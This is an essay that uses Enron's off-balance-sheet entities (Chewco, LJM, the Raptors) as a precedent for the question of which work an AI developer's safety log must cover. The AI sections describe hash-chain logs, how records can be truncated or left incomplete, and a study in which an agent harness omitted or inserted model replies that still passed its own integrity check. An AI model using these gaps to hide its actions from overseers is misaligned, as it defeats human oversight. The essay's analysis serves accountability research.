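# Enron's off-balance-sheet entities as a precedent for AI development outside a developer's safety records

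## Reporting boundaries in company accounts and in AI safety logs

A reporting boundary is the rule that determines which entities' and people's work must appear in a set of accounts or a log. It matters because a record can mislead even when every entry is accurate. If a company owes money through an entity outside the boundary, each debt in its accounts may be correctly stated, but the total will be too low. The best-known case is Enron, a Houston energy company that went bankrupt in December 2001. It kept billions of dollars of debt in entities that its accounts treated as independent. US standard-setters then rewrote the boundary rule to base it on who actually directs such an entity and who benefits from it.

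Developers of advanced AI face a similar boundary question with safety logs. Researchers have proposed that developers keep a running record of what they trained, how they tested it and who approved its use, in a form that exposes later tampering. But subsidiaries, contractors and cloud partners also do work that a developer directs or benefits from, and careful record-keeping does not settle whether that work belongs in the log.

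### Consolidation and the 3% test

Accountants handle related entities through consolidation, which means including another entity's assets, debts and results in a company's own accounts as if the two were one. For example, a company might owe $100m and sponsor an entity (set it up and arrange its business) that owes another $50m. With consolidation, the company reports debt of $150m. Without it, the company reports $100m, and the other $50m is off-balance-sheet. The lenders, assets and cash are the same either way, but the reported ratios differ. If the company has $100m of shareholders' equity, its reported debt is 1.5 times equity with consolidation and 1.0 times without it.

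Enron cared a great deal about such ratios. *Report of Investigation* (Powers, Troubh and Winokur, 2002), written by a committee that Enron's board appointed as the company was collapsing, describes a business investing heavily in projects that would earn little for years. More borrowing would have threatened the credit rating on which its energy trading depended, and issuing more shares would have diluted earnings. Separate entities could borrow without either effect, provided Enron did not have to consolidate them.

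Many of these were special-purpose entities (SPEs): companies, partnerships or trusts with one narrow purpose, often to hold assets and borrow against them. Most SPEs are not used to hide anything. Kavanagh (2003), in *The Uses and Abuses of Structured Finance*, describes how General Motors' lending arm sold a pool of car loans to an SPE. The SPE paid for the loans by selling securities to investors, who received the drivers' repayments and took on the risk of those loans but not the risk of General Motors. A reinsurer can sponsor an SPE that sells catastrophe bonds, whose holders earn high interest but lose money if a bad enough earthquake or hurricane strikes. The backers of a power plant can transfer its sales contract to an SPE that borrows against the income. An SPE can also be kept on the balance sheet. Enron's competitors, for example, often put their energy trading into single-purpose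 subsidiaries and consolidated them in full.

Kavanagh thought Enron's vehicles were too unlike normal ones to justify tightening the rules. The Basel Committee's *Report on Special Purpose Entities* (2009), which bank supervisors published after the mortgage crisis, agreed that using SPEs is "not inherently problematic", but found serious deficiencies in how firms had understood and managed the entities' risks.

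In US accounting, Accounting Research Bulletin 51, issued in 1959, presumed that "consolidated statements are more meaningful than separate statements" where one company has a controlling financial interest in another. By the late 1990s, a sponsor could overcome that presumption for an SPE by meeting two conditions, which Powers and colleagues set out. First, an independent owner had to control the SPE, a judgement that depended on the investors' relative rights. Second, that owner had to put in real equity and leave it at risk for the whole life of the deal. Staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) treated 3% of the SPE's total capital as the minimum, and money backed by a guarantee did not count towards it.

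This 3% test was easy to meet. An entity with $50m of debt and 3% equity has total capital of $50m ÷ 0.97, or about $51.5m, so an outside investment of roughly $1.5m could keep the whole $50m off the sponsor's balance sheet. The control condition was also weak because, as an SEC staff report (2005) explains, the activities of many SPEs were fixed at formation. An outside owner could hold all the votes and have nothing left to vote on, while the SPE operated almost entirely for its sponsor. The SEC staff noted that people had seen this problem before Enron failed.

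### Enron's collapse

From the early 1990s Enron used special-purpose entities (SPEs) across much of its business, and its own finance staff ran some of the partnerships it dealt with. On 16 October 2001 it announced a $544m after-tax charge against earnings and a $1.2bn cut in shareholders' equity, both from dealings with a partnership that its finance chief, Andrew Fastow, had created and managed. On 8 November it said it would restate its accounts back to 1997 because it had wrongly left certain entities out of its consolidated accounts. Powers and colleagues record that the restatement raised reported debt by between $561m and $711m for each year from 1997 to 2000. Enron filed for bankruptcy on 2 December 2001, then the largest bankruptcy in US history.

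The restatement captured only a small part of what was missing. Neal Batson, the court-appointed bankruptcy examiner, calculated that without its financing techniques Enron would have reported debt of $22.1bn for 2000, instead of the $10.2bn it did report. The restatement added $628m for that year. According to the same SEC staff report, on 19 November 2001 Enron published accounts showing about $13bn of debt and told its bankers that it owed about $38bn. About $14bn of the difference came from structured deals using SPEs. Part of the rest was on the balance sheet but not labelled as debt, so it was still inside the reporting boundary. The Levin Center's *Congress and the Enron Scandal* cites Senate documents showing that Enron held at least $27bn of assets, almost half its total, in related entities off its books.

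How much of this broke the rules is a separate question. Powers and colleagues examined only the SPEs in deals with partnerships that Enron employees ran. They could not compel testimony, and Fastow declined to answer most of their questions.

### What a tamper-evident log can prove

*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) describes in detail what a development log might hold. Hooks in the training software write an entry when a training run starts, when it saves a version of the model and when an evaluation finishes, recording the data, code, settings and results. People add entries for approvals, waivers of normal controls and formal attestations, each with an owner and a reason. Further entries show which version went live and how it was configured. An auditor could then check that the version in use had been tested and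 approved. The proposal has a working prototype, but nobody is obliged to adopt it.

A log for the most advanced developers would also have to cover tests for dangerous capabilities and the use of models inside the company. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue in *Frontier AI Auditing* that audits should cover internal use because a model can cause harm without reaching a customer.

The prototype exposes tampering with a hash chain. A hash function turns any text into a short fingerprint that changes if the text does. The fingerprint of each entry depends on the entry's own contents and on the fingerprint before it:

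fingerprint(n) = H(entry n, fingerprint(n − 1))

Suppose entry 40 records a failed capability test, and someone later changes it to a pass. An auditor who recomputes the chain gets a new fingerprint for entry 40 that does not match the one stored in entry 41. The mismatch shows where the edit happened. Deleting entry 40 breaks the chain in the same place. *NovaFabric* (2026), which describes a recorder for AI agents, traces this method from Haber and Stornetta's linked time-stamps to Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for website security certificates.

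A chain alone, however, does not stop whoever controls the log from altering an entry and recomputing every fingerprint after it. They can also cut off the latest entries, since the beginning of a valid chain is itself a valid chain. *BioFirewall* (2026), a screening system for AI-assisted genome design, has this weakness by its designers' account, and their remedy is to lodge the latest fingerprint with a second party. Ojewale and colleagues slightly overstate what a chain can detect when they write that replaying it shows whether anyone has truncated the log, although they also suggest outside time-stamping for stronger protection.

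Storing the fingerprint elsewhere still proves only that nobody has altered the entries, not that the developer entered everything. Ojewale and colleagues call a verified timeline "complete relative to the stored log", which means it can still omit events that were never logged. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), another design for recording AI agents, calls completeness an "explicit non-goal".

Financial auditors have long tested separately whether the recorded events happened (occurrence) and whether the record includes every event (completeness). Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, applies the distinction to agents and proves that no seal on a party's own entries can establish completeness. The proof applies quite directly to a developer as well. In one possible history, a developer carries out four training runs and logs all four. In a second, it also directs a fifth run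 at a partner company and never logs it. The log is identical in both histories, including every fingerprint, so any check based only on the log must give the same verdict in both, and a verdict of "complete" would be wrong in the second. Stronger signatures cannot help, because the fifth run has no log entry to sign. However, one reliable outside record of that run is enough to prove the log incomplete.

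Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hearsay*, tested this on harnesses, the programs that run an AI agent and record what it did. They made one harness omit a reply from the AI model in 14 runs and insert a sentence the model never wrote in 14 others. All 28 records passed the harness's own hash-chain check. Careful reading did not find the omissions either. One AI model judged 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. Another judged 8 of the 14 unfaithful, but also 11 of 14 honest ones. A separate record of the traffic between harness and model, which the researchers kept outside the harness, exposed all 28 alterations, as Zhao reports.

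That second record also revealed gaps that nobody had created deliberately. In 19 of 28 runs in one set, the records saved by SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lacked some of the model's actions. When SWE-agent could not accept a reply, it recorded neither the reply nor its refusal. The omissions came from the harness's design, and the records looked orderly. A gap in a log is therefore poor evidence that anyone meant to hide something.

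These were short runs in a laboratory, and the second record worked because all the traffic had to pass through a point that Dai and colleagues controlled. A company's development work has no obvious equivalent. A training job on a partner's machines can run without touching the developer's own systems. Before anyone can compare the two sets of records, someone has to decide that the partner's records are relevant, which again means deciding where the reporting boundary lies.

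### Whether anyone must keep such a log

For now, the AI safety log is largely hypothetical. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines mainly by the computing power they use in training. The largest must publish a safety framework with their rules for testing their most capable models and managing severe risks. They must also publish summaries of their risk assessments with each new model, and regularly send the state summaries of any assessments of risk from internal use. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The duty to keep records is narrow, requiring only that a developer that redacts a published document keep the unredacted information for five years.

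The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* follows the same pattern, with 72 hours to report an incident. The transparency and reporting provisions of both laws do not require any running log of development work. New York could go further without a new statute. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that the amended act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and gives the state's financial regulator broad rulemaking authority.

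Article 12 of the EU AI Act requires automatic logging only for systems that the act classes as high-risk, and it covers what a system does in operation. The duty starts in December 2027 for some of these systems and August 2028 for others. A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes technical standards for the internet, would require agent systems that follow it to keep tamper-evident audit records. Zhao points out that such a draft creates no legal duty.

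No frontier developer appears to have publicly committed to keeping a tamper-evident log of its development work. Outside audits do not yet make up for that. Brundage and colleagues sort audits into four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, auditors depend heavily on what the company gives them. The top two levels are not yet feasible, and only the highest would let an auditor rule out serious deception.

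### Unreported debt and unreported development work

The comparison with Enron likens a debt held by an unconsolidated entity to development work, such as a training run or a capability test, done by someone other than the developer. Either can be missing from the record even when every entry in it passes inspection, so both kinds of record need a rule about whose activity counts. Accounting has had such a rule for decades and has had to fix it. Logs of AI development work have no settled rule, since neither state law requires such a log.

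The parallel is imperfect. Debt is measured in dollars, so an investigator can calculate how much is missing from the accounts, as Batson did, but development work has no common unit. Computing operations come closest, and both state laws use them to define which developers are covered, but a skipped test or a month of unlogged internal use can't be converted into operations. An auditor can also ask a lender, which keeps its own books, what the company owes. A cloud provider's usage records might provide a similar check on a training run that uses rented hardware. Where the developer or its partner owns the hardware, there may be no outside party with records to check.

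No one has documented an AI developer deliberately placing work in another entity to keep it out of a safety record. Financing vehicles, cloud partnerships and hired teams are ordinary business, and companies announce many of them. But announcing a deal does not put the work done under it into a safety log. The Enron comparison can be useful without any finding of concealment if a developer can direct or benefit from work that its own log leaves out even when kept correctly.

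## Chewco, 1997: an entity without enough outside equity

Chewco was a partnership that Enron helped set up in late 1997 to buy a stake in another partnership, JEDI. Together the two account for all the debt that Enron added to its books in the November 2001 restatement. As far as Powers and colleagues knew, Chewco was the first SPE run by an Enron employee that the company's finance group used to keep a large investment partnership out of the consolidated accounts.

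### JEDI and the CalPERS buyout

In 1993 Enron and the California Public Employees' Retirement System (CalPERS), a pension fund independent of Enron, formed Joint Energy Development Investments (JEDI). Enron contributed $250m of its own shares and CalPERS contributed $250m in cash, so half of JEDI's capital came from an outside investor. Enron was the general partner, which normally runs a partnership, and CalPERS was the limited partner, which normally just invests. In JEDI, however, the two shared control, so Enron did not consolidate it and reported only its share of JEDI's gains and losses.

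By 1997 Enron wanted CalPERS to join a larger, $1bn partnership but believed the fund would not also stay in JEDI, so Enron agreed to buy out CalPERS' interest in JEDI for $383m. Without a new independent partner to replace CalPERS, Enron would have to consolidate JEDI.

Fastow, the finance chief, proposed that a new entity, Chewco, buy the stake. He planned to manage it himself, with outside investors supplying most of the equity. Lawyers told him that Enron would have to disclose his role to shareholders and that he would need approval under the company's code of conduct. Michael Kopper, who worked for Fastow, took his place. Kopper was not a senior officer, so Enron did not have to disclose his role to shareholders, but he still needed approval under the code.

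The purchase went ahead in November with temporary financing. Chewco and its owners borrowed the full $383m from two banks, and Enron guaranteed the loans. Enron's outside law firm, Vinson & Elkins, drew up the papers for Chewco and its parent entities in about 48 hours. Chewco had no outside equity yet, and the Enron employees on the deal understood that it did not qualify to stay off Enron's balance sheet. They intended to replace the loans with a qualifying structure by the end of the year.

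### The Barclays "equity loans"

Enron and Kopper could not find outside investors. The structure they settled on in December had three parts:

- a $240m loan from Barclays, a British bank, which Enron guaranteed
- a $132m advance from JEDI itself
- $11.5m that Enron and Chewco called equity

Kopper put in about $125,000 of the $11.5m. Barclays advanced the other $11.4m to two companies, Big River and Little River. Little River owned Big River, which was Chewco's limited partner, and the money reached Chewco as a partner's capital contribution.

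The 3% test required an outsider to put in equity rather than a loan. A lender is owed a set return and gets paid before the owners, who take whatever is left and lose their money first. Barclays's papers with Big River and Little River resembled promissory notes and loan agreements, but the parties titled them "certificates" and "funding agreements". The two companies owed Barclays a "yield" at a specified percentage rate, where an ordinary borrower would owe interest. This wording let Barclays treat the advances as loans, which it wanted for business and regulatory reasons, while Enron and Chewco could treat them as equity for accounting purposes. Powers and colleagues note that this was not unusual in SPE financing at the time, and they do not base their conclusion on it.

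Chewco lacked enough outside equity because of the security that Barclays demanded. Under an early version of the deal, meant to preserve the appearance of equity, Big River and Little River would have built up cash reserves only from the last 3% of any money that JEDI distributed to Chewco, and Barclays could not have drawn on the reserves if that took Chewco's equity below 3%. Barclays ultimately insisted on $6.6m in cash at closing, all of it pledged to secure repayment of its $11.4m.

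The cash came from JEDI, the partnership that Enron wanted to keep off its books. JEDI had recently sold an energy company and owed Chewco $16.6m of the proceeds. In a letter dated 30 December 1997, an Enron officer and Kopper agreed that Chewco could use part of this money to fund the reserve accounts. JEDI wired the $6.6m to Barclays the same day, as collateral protecting Chewco's supposed outside investor.

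Chewco's capital was $240m + $132m + $11.5m = $383.5m, and 3% of that is about $11.5m. The $11.5m of equity could therefore meet the 3% minimum only if every dollar of it was at risk.

| How to count the equity | Amount | Share of capital |
|---|---|---|
| All of it, as Enron did | $11.5m | 3.0% |
| Without Kopper's money, because he worked for Enron | $11.4m | 2.97% |
| All of it, less the cash collateral | $4.9m | 1.3% |
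| Barclays' money treated as debt | $0.125m | 0.03% |

If the Barclays money was really debt, the only equity left belonged to an Enron employee, so Chewco had no outside equity. Even if all of that money qualified as equity, the collateral left at most 1.3% at risk, less than half of what the test required.

The other 97% of Chewco's capital was either a loan that Enron guaranteed or money from JEDI, which the 3% test allowed. Joseph Berardino, chief executive of Enron's auditor, Arthur Andersen, told a House Financial Services Committee hearing ten days after the bankruptcy that a sponsor could keep 97% of an entity's risks and rewards and still leave it off the balance sheet (*The Enron Collapse*, 2001). He added that Andersen had favoured looking at risks and rewards but had lost that debate within the profession.

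### Who controlled Chewco

Chewco also needed an independent owner in control, regardless of its equity. In November it clearly failed this requirement, because Kopper had complete authority over it.

Enron and Kopper made two changes in December, apparently to deal with this. They turned Chewco into a limited partnership, with Kopper managing its general partner under modest restrictions. Kopper also transferred his interests in Big River and Little River to William Dodson, which left him with no formal interest in Chewco's limited partner. By the time of the investigation, it was common knowledge among Enron's finance staff that Kopper and Dodson were domestic partners. The committee had no information about what their relationship had been in December 1997.

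Accountants presumed that a general partner controlled a partnership, but a company could rebut the presumption by showing that the general partner did not control the major operating and financial decisions. Powers and colleagues thought, with some doubts, that the new restrictions might have met that standard. They were also unsure whether Kopper's control would have counted as Enron's, since he may have been too junior for his actions to be treated as the company's.

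Chewco might have passed this part of the test, which is odd given how it operated. An Enron employee did most of its paperwork on Enron's time. When Enron and Chewco negotiated how to split JEDI's profits, Fastow told Enron's negotiator, who reported to him, that he was pushing too hard. The negotiator believed he could have won better terms for Enron if Fastow had let him continue.

As far as the committee could find, Kopper never obtained the approval he needed. The code of conduct barred employees from owning part of a business that dealt with Enron unless they disclosed it in writing to the chairman and chief executive, who had to determine that it did not harm the company. Kenneth Lay, who held both posts, said that he did not know Kopper and that nobody had asked for his approval. Jeffrey Skilling, then Enron's president, said he had approved Kopper's role, but the code required Lay's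 approval, and the committee found no written record of Skilling's.

The board also knew little about Chewco. At an executive committee meeting on 5 November 1997, Fastow described Chewco as unaffiliated with Enron. He showed a diagram that included $11m of "equity" but gave no source for it. Kopper was on the call, but the minutes do not mention his personal part in the deal. The directors approved Enron's guarantee of Chewco's borrowing.

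Kopper received about $2m in fees from the arrangement over three years, and the committee could not identify what he had done to earn them. When Enron bought out Chewco in March 2001, he and Dodson ended up with about $10.5m on their $125,000 investment. Jeffrey McMahon, Enron's treasurer when the talks began, said he had proposed a return of $1m. Enron paid Chewco another $2.6m that September to cover taxes on the buyout, although an in-house lawyer said he had told Fastow that Enron did not owe it. Independent parties can also agree to lopsided terms, but Fastow took part in the negotiations on Enron's side while sharing undisclosed business interests with Kopper.

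### How one failed test brought in two entities

Once Chewco failed the 3% test, Enron had to consolidate it. Enron then had to consolidate JEDI too. It had kept JEDI out of its accounts on the basis that it shared control of JEDI with an independent partner, but that partner was Chewco, which no longer counted as independent.

Enron's *Notification of Late Filing* (2001) includes the restatement it announced on 8 November and gives the effect of adding both entities for each year. Three months later, Powers and colleagues published income figures that differ for 1997 and 1998.

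| Year | Net income first reported | Reduction, per Enron | Reduction, per Powers and colleagues | Debt first reported | Debt added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | $105m | $45m | $28m | $6,254m | $711m |
| 1998 | $703m | $107m | $133m | $7,357m | $561m |
| 1999 | $893m | $153m | $153m | $8,152m | $685m |
| 2000 | $979m | $91m | $91m | $10,229m | $628m |

On either set of figures, the restatement removed about 15% of the net income Enron had originally reported for the four years. The debt figures are year-end balances, so adding them up would count much of the same borrowing more than once. The restatement added the most debt in 1997, about 11% of what Enron had first reported. Enron also restated for a third entity, a subsidiary of one of Fastow's LJM partnerships, but this added no debt.

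Consolidation lowered Enron's income as well as raising its debt, because it cancels gains that a company makes from its own entities. JEDI held 12 million Enron shares, and Enron had been recording part of the rise in their price as income. A company generally cannot count a rise in its own shares as profit. Andersen's working papers indicate that Enron recorded $126m this way in the first quarter of 2000 alone. When the shares fell a year later, Enron did not record its portion of the loss, about $90m.

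Chewco also paid Enron $10m up front for guaranteeing the Barclays loan, using money from JEDI, and Enron recorded the whole amount as income in December 1997. Powers and colleagues considered this wrong even apart from consolidation, since a company should generally spread such a fee over the life of the guarantee.

### What Andersen said it had not seen

Andersen reviewed the Chewco deal in 1997 and billed Enron $80,000 for the work. According to Berardino's account, reported in the trade magazine Oil and Gas Investor, Enron had given the auditors information showing that about $11.4m of Chewco's money came from a large international financial institution unrelated to Enron. Andersen concluded that Chewco met the 3% test.

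The Los Angeles Times' *Enron Was Warned of Violations, Auditor Says* quotes the next part of his testimony, that Andersen had "recently learned" of a separate agreement giving the bank cash collateral for half of its investment. CFO, a magazine for finance executives, reported his claim that Andersen would have required consolidation if it had known. On 2 November 2001, Andersen notified Enron's audit committee of possible illegal acts, because withholding information from an auditor can be a crime.

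Questioned later in the U.S. House of Representatives hearing, Berardino said the outside investor had met the requirement "in one end of the Enron house". He said Enron had offered the same investor a compensating balance, meaning the cash collateral, in a completely separate part of the company. Together, the two arrangements failed the test. He said Andersen did not know whether this was wilful.

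Andersen had an obvious interest in this version, and the committee could neither confirm nor disprove it. The working papers the committee saw indicate that Andersen knew about JEDI's $16.6m distribution to Chewco and had traced the cash payments to JEDI's records. The $6.6m of collateral came out of that distribution, but it remained unclear whether the auditors found the collateral or should have found it. By Berardino's own account, Andersen also knew that a financial institution had supplied nearly all the equity.

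The committee saw only some of Andersen's papers and could not interview the staff who knew about the deal. Berardino disputed that his firm had been unhelpful. According to CNN/Money (2002), he told Congress that Enron had stopped trying to include Andersen in the investigation.

### What the committee could not establish

Recollections inside Enron also conflicted. Many people who had worked on the deal, including the Enron officer who signed the letter of 30 December and authorised the wire transfer, told the committee that they did not remember the reserve accounts. Others said that staff had known about the collateral and discussed it openly, and a substantial amount of paperwork from the time supports them.

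Ben Glisan, who was responsible for Enron's accounting on the deal, was following the guidance on outside equity closely in 1997. The evidence indicates that he attended meetings where people discussed the collateral. When Enron confronted him about the collateral in October 2001, he apparently agreed that it ruled out any reasonable argument that Chewco had met the outside equity test, but said he had not known about it at the time. Powers and colleagues found it implausible that an accountant who knew about the collateral could have thought Chewco met the test.

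The committee could not determine why the deal went ahead in this form, and Kopper, Glisan and Andersen all declined to discuss it with the committee. Enron had good reason to meet the 3% rule, since another $6.6m of outside money at risk would have been enough, and the failure brought $711m of debt onto its 1997 balance sheet. This makes a deliberate corporate plan to break the rule hard to explain, but does not rule one out. Writing in February 2002, before the criminal cases, the committee left open whether the cause was bad judgement, carelessness, or employees putting their own interests ahead of Enron's.

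The 2001 buyout provides a little more evidence of concealment. The purchase agreement described a $5.7m item as "breakage costs", although it covered payments due to Enron under the JEDI partnership agreement. The committee found some evidence that the people involved chose this vague label because it was less likely to attract Andersen's attention.

The letter about the collateral came to light only because of press reports, which prompted Enron's board to ask for a briefing on Chewco in late October 2001. The company's accountants and lawyers then went through the documents, found the papers on the reserve accounts and showed them to Andersen. Once they had all the papers together, both sides concluded that Chewco had clearly failed the test from the start. In 1997 Andersen had checked Chewco's independence against documents showing $11.4m from an unrelated bank. The documents it said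 it saw did not include the side agreement that took more than half of that money out of risk. A reviewer can reliably check an entity's independence on paper only with every agreement between the parties, including those missing from the entity's own file.

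## LJM and the Raptors, 1999–2001: outside partners run by Enron's finance chief

In 1999 Enron's directors knowingly let the company's chief financial officer, Andrew Fastow, run two partnerships, LJM1 and LJM2, that would do business with Enron. Most of the directors apparently did not know that a far less senior employee ran Chewco. The LJM partnerships made more than 20 deals with Enron over the next two years. In some they bought assets that Enron wanted off its books, and in others they supplied the outside equity that an SPE needed to stay unconsolidated.

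### Two partnerships with Fastow in charge

Fastow formed LJM1 in June 1999 for one deal. He put in $1m and raised $15m from two limited partners, apparently linked to the banks Credit Suisse First Boston and NatWest. The much larger LJM2 followed in October. Powers and colleagues understood that it had commitments of $394m and about 50 limited partners, including the MacArthur Foundation and an Arkansas teachers' pension fund.

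Fastow told the board that LJM2 would give Enron a fast and well-informed buyer for assets it wanted to sell. Investors read in LJM2's offering document that his access to Enron's information would "contribute to superior returns". The directors discussed the conflict of interest, decided that controls could manage it, and accepted that his role would not harm Enron.

Unlike Chewco, the LJM partnerships had substantial outside money, but Powers and colleagues found that the accounting rules did not make clear whether Enron controlled them through Fastow. He managed both partnerships, though their limited partners had to approve some investments, and those in LJM2 could remove him without cause if holders of 75% of their interests (later two-thirds) agreed. In practice there was little separation between LJM and Enron. Enron employees worked for LJM at their Enron desks, next to colleagues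 who were acting for Enron.

### Assets that Enron sold and bought back

In the second half of 1999, Enron sold interests in seven assets to the partnerships, each time shortly before a quarter ended. The sales took the assets off Enron's balance sheet and in some cases produced a gain. Enron later bought back five of the seven, some within three months. The partnerships made a profit every time, even when the asset appeared to have lost value.

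One of the assets was a Polish power plant. Enron could not find another buyer before the end of the year, so on 21 December LJM2 paid $30m for a 75% interest, and Enron recorded a gain of about $16m. On 29 March 2000, Enron and a partnership it had invested in paid LJM2 $31.9m to buy the interest back, which gave LJM2 an annual return of about 25%.

A sale could also be worth much more to Enron than the price it received. LJM1 paid $11.3m for 13% of a power project in Cuiabá, Brazil. Enron then claimed that it no longer controlled the project company, which let it record $65m of income on a related gas contract. Although the project ran into serious technical and environmental problems, Enron bought the stake back in August 2001 for $14.4m.

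Enron may have had business reasons for this. The employee who negotiated the buy-back said that Enron badly needed the board seat that came with the stake. But another employee said Fastow had told her there was a clear understanding that Enron would buy the stake back if nobody else did. If so, LJM1's money was never at risk and Enron should have kept the project company on its books. Powers and colleagues could not determine whether such an understanding existed, but found some evidence of unwritten promises to protect LJM from loss in three of the deals.

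### Real hedges and the Rhythms deal

A hedge is a way of paying someone else to take a risk. Suppose a company owns shares worth $100m and worries that they will fall. It can pay a bank for a put option, which is the right to sell the shares to the bank at $100m on a later date. If the shares drop to $60m, the bank bears the $40m loss and the company loses only the price of the option. The hedge works only if the bank can pay from its own resources.

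Enron had a good reason to want a hedge in 1999. It had bought shares in Rhythms NetConnections, an internet service provider, for $10m, and after Rhythms went public they were worth about $300m. Enron had agreed not to sell them before the end of the year, and it recorded every change in their price as income or loss. A commercial hedge on such a large holding in a thinly traded stock would have been prohibitively expensive, if anyone had been willing to sell one.

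Fastow and Ben Glisan, the accountant who had worked on Chewco, designed a hedge that used Enron's own shares. On 30 June 1999 Enron gave LJM1 shares with a market value of $276m. LJM1 could not sell most of them for four years, so the parties valued the shares at $108m less than their market value. LJM1 put just under half of the shares, along with $3.75m in cash, into a new entity called Swap Sub. In return for the shares, Enron received a $64m promissory note from LJM1 and a put option from Swap Sub that let Enron sell its Rhythms shares for $56 each in 2004.

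If Rhythms fell, Swap Sub would have to pay Enron largely with Enron shares. If Enron's share price fell as well, Swap Sub might not be able to pay at all. Vincent Kaminski, who ran Enron's research group, said his analysts calculated in early 2000 that Swap Sub had a 68% chance of defaulting.

Swap Sub also failed the 3% test from the day it was formed:

- assets: $3.75m in cash + about $80m in restricted Enron shares = $83.75m
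- liability under the put option: about $104m
- equity: $83.75m − $104m = about −$20m

An entity that owes more than it owns has no outside equity at risk. But at the full market price, the same Enron shares would have been worth about $130m, and Swap Sub would have had about $30m of equity. Some calculations in Arthur Andersen's papers used the full price, which may be why the auditors accepted leaving Swap Sub off Enron's balance sheet. Andersen's chief executive later told Congress that the auditors had made an error. Swap Sub was the third entity in the November 2001 restatement, and consolidating it cut Enron's net income by $95m for 1999 and $8m for 2000.

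Enron ended the arrangement in spring 2000 on terms that Fastow proposed. It gave up options worth $207m and about $27m in cash, and took back Enron shares that it valued at $234m without discounting for the restriction on selling them. With a suitable discount, the shares were worth about $161m, so Enron gave up over $70m more than it received.

Fastow had promised the board that he would not profit from the Enron shares in the deal. But his family's foundation put $25,000 into a partnership with an interest in the termination and received $4.5m about two months later. Glisan and an Enron lawyer each invested $5,800 and made about $1m. Powers and colleagues found no evidence that any of them had obtained the approval Enron's code of conduct required.

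### Raptor I, step by step

The Raptors were four SPEs that Enron and LJM2 created in 2000 to extend the Rhythms idea to many more investments. The first used a company called Talon.

1. LJM2 invested $30m in cash, which was Talon's only outside equity.
2. Enron contributed its own shares, and contracts to receive more of them, with a market value of about $537m, plus a $50m promissory note. Talon could not sell, pledge or hedge the shares for three years, so Enron valued them at $187m below the market price. Talon gave Enron a note for $400m in return.
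3. Enron paid Talon $41m for a put option on Enron's own shares.
4. Talon recorded nearly all of the $41m as income and paid $41m to LJM2.
5. Talon then agreed to cover Enron's losses on investments with a total face value of about $734m.

The option in step 3 made little commercial sense. It gave Enron the right to sell about 7.2 million of its shares to Talon for $57.50 each in October 2000. The shares were trading at $68 when Enron bought the option, so it was betting on a steep fall in its own share price. But Talon could not have paid in full if the price had fallen far below $57.50, because apart from Enron stock it had only $71m, or about $10 per share. The option was therefore worth much less than $41m.

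The payment did serve another purpose, because under an unwritten understanding Talon would not hedge anything until LJM2 had received $41m or a 30% annualised return, whichever was greater. Enron and Talon settled the option early, in August. Talon returned $4m of the premium to Enron but paid LJM2 the full $41m.

LJM2 now had all its money back and another $11m. Its $30m still counted as at risk under the 3% test because the accountants treated the $41m as profit on the investment, not repayment of it. But Fastow told LJM2's investors in April 2001 that the partnership "had already received its return of and on capital". Powers and colleagues concluded that LJM2 no longer appeared to have enough equity at risk. The 3% test assumed that an outside owner would look after the entity's interests because it had money to lose, but LJM2 had very little still at stake in Talon.

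Fastow signed the hedges for Talon, and Enron's chief accounting officer, Richard Causey, signed them for Enron. They dated all the contracts 3 August 2000, but agreed many of them, and possibly all, only in mid-September. One contract covered shares in Avici Systems, which reached a record $162.50 on 3 August and fell to $95 by the end of September. The earlier date allowed Enron to offset nearly $75m of losses, most of which had already happened.

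Powers and colleagues found no direct evidence of why Enron chose that day. Using a single date also saved work, because Andersen wanted a new 3% calculation each time Talon made a deal. An owner with its own money at stake would probably have objected to insuring losses that had already occurred.

### Why Enron still bore the risk

Most of the hedges were total return swaps, under which Talon would receive any future gain on an investment and pay Enron for any future loss. If an investment fell from $100m to $70m, Enron recorded a $30m loss on the investment and a $30m gain on the swap, so its reported income did not change.

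Enron calculated that Talon could lose $217m before it ran out of money. At full market prices, Talon held $617m ($537m + $50m + $30m) and owed Enron $400m. LJM2 had supplied $30m of the $217m, and the other $187m was the discount on Enron's shares. In effect, the Raptors let Enron use the value of its own shares, which it could not report directly as income, to cancel losses that it should have reported.

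Some people at Enron understood this. Notes on the papers for the finance committee's meeting of 1 May 2000, apparently in the corporate secretary's handwriting, read "Does not transfer economic risk but transfers P&L [profit and loss] volatility". The board approved Raptor I the next day.

Raptor III was even more fragile. It hedged Enron's interest in the New Power Company, an electricity and gas retailer that Enron had created, and its main asset was New Power stock. If the stock fell, Raptor III would owe more and have less to pay with. New Power went public at $21 a share in October 2000 and was trading below $10 by mid-November. LJM2 had already received $39.5m, within about a week of investing $30m.

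### What happened when the shares fell

Enron's investments lost value in late 2000, and then its share price fell. By December, Raptors I and III could not cover what they owed. Enron had the four Raptors guarantee one another for 45 days, so that the stronger two covered the weaker two over the year-end, and Enron recorded no loss.

Andersen agreed to this at the time. A memo in its files, dated 28 December 2000, describes a consultation with two of the firm's partners in Chicago. An amended version from October 2001 adds that those partners had said the guarantee was not an acceptable way to avoid the loss.

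By late March 2001 the shortfall was $504m. Enron restructured the Raptors instead of reporting it. Among other changes, Enron sold them another 12 million of its shares at $47 each, when the market price was $61. The discount gave them roughly another $170m to cover losses. Enron justified the discount by barring the Raptors from selling or hedging the shares for four years, but it also agreed to hedge the shares for them. Its research group had calculated the discount without knowing about the hedge. Enron recorded a loss of $36.6m for the quarter.

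Powers and colleagues worked out what Enron's pre-tax earnings would have been without the Raptors.

| Quarter | Reported | Without the Raptors |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2000 | $364m | $295m |
| October–December 2000 | $286m | −$176m |
| January–March 2001 | $536m | $281m |
| April–June 2001 | $530m | $490m |
| July–September 2001, before the termination charge | −$210m | −$461m |
| Total | $1,506m | $429m |

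The total falls by 72%. This figure is only an estimate of what the Raptors added to reported earnings, because nobody can know what else Enron might have done about its losses. Chewco mainly kept debt out of Enron's accounts, while the Raptors let Enron report income from an entity that it was largely funding itself.

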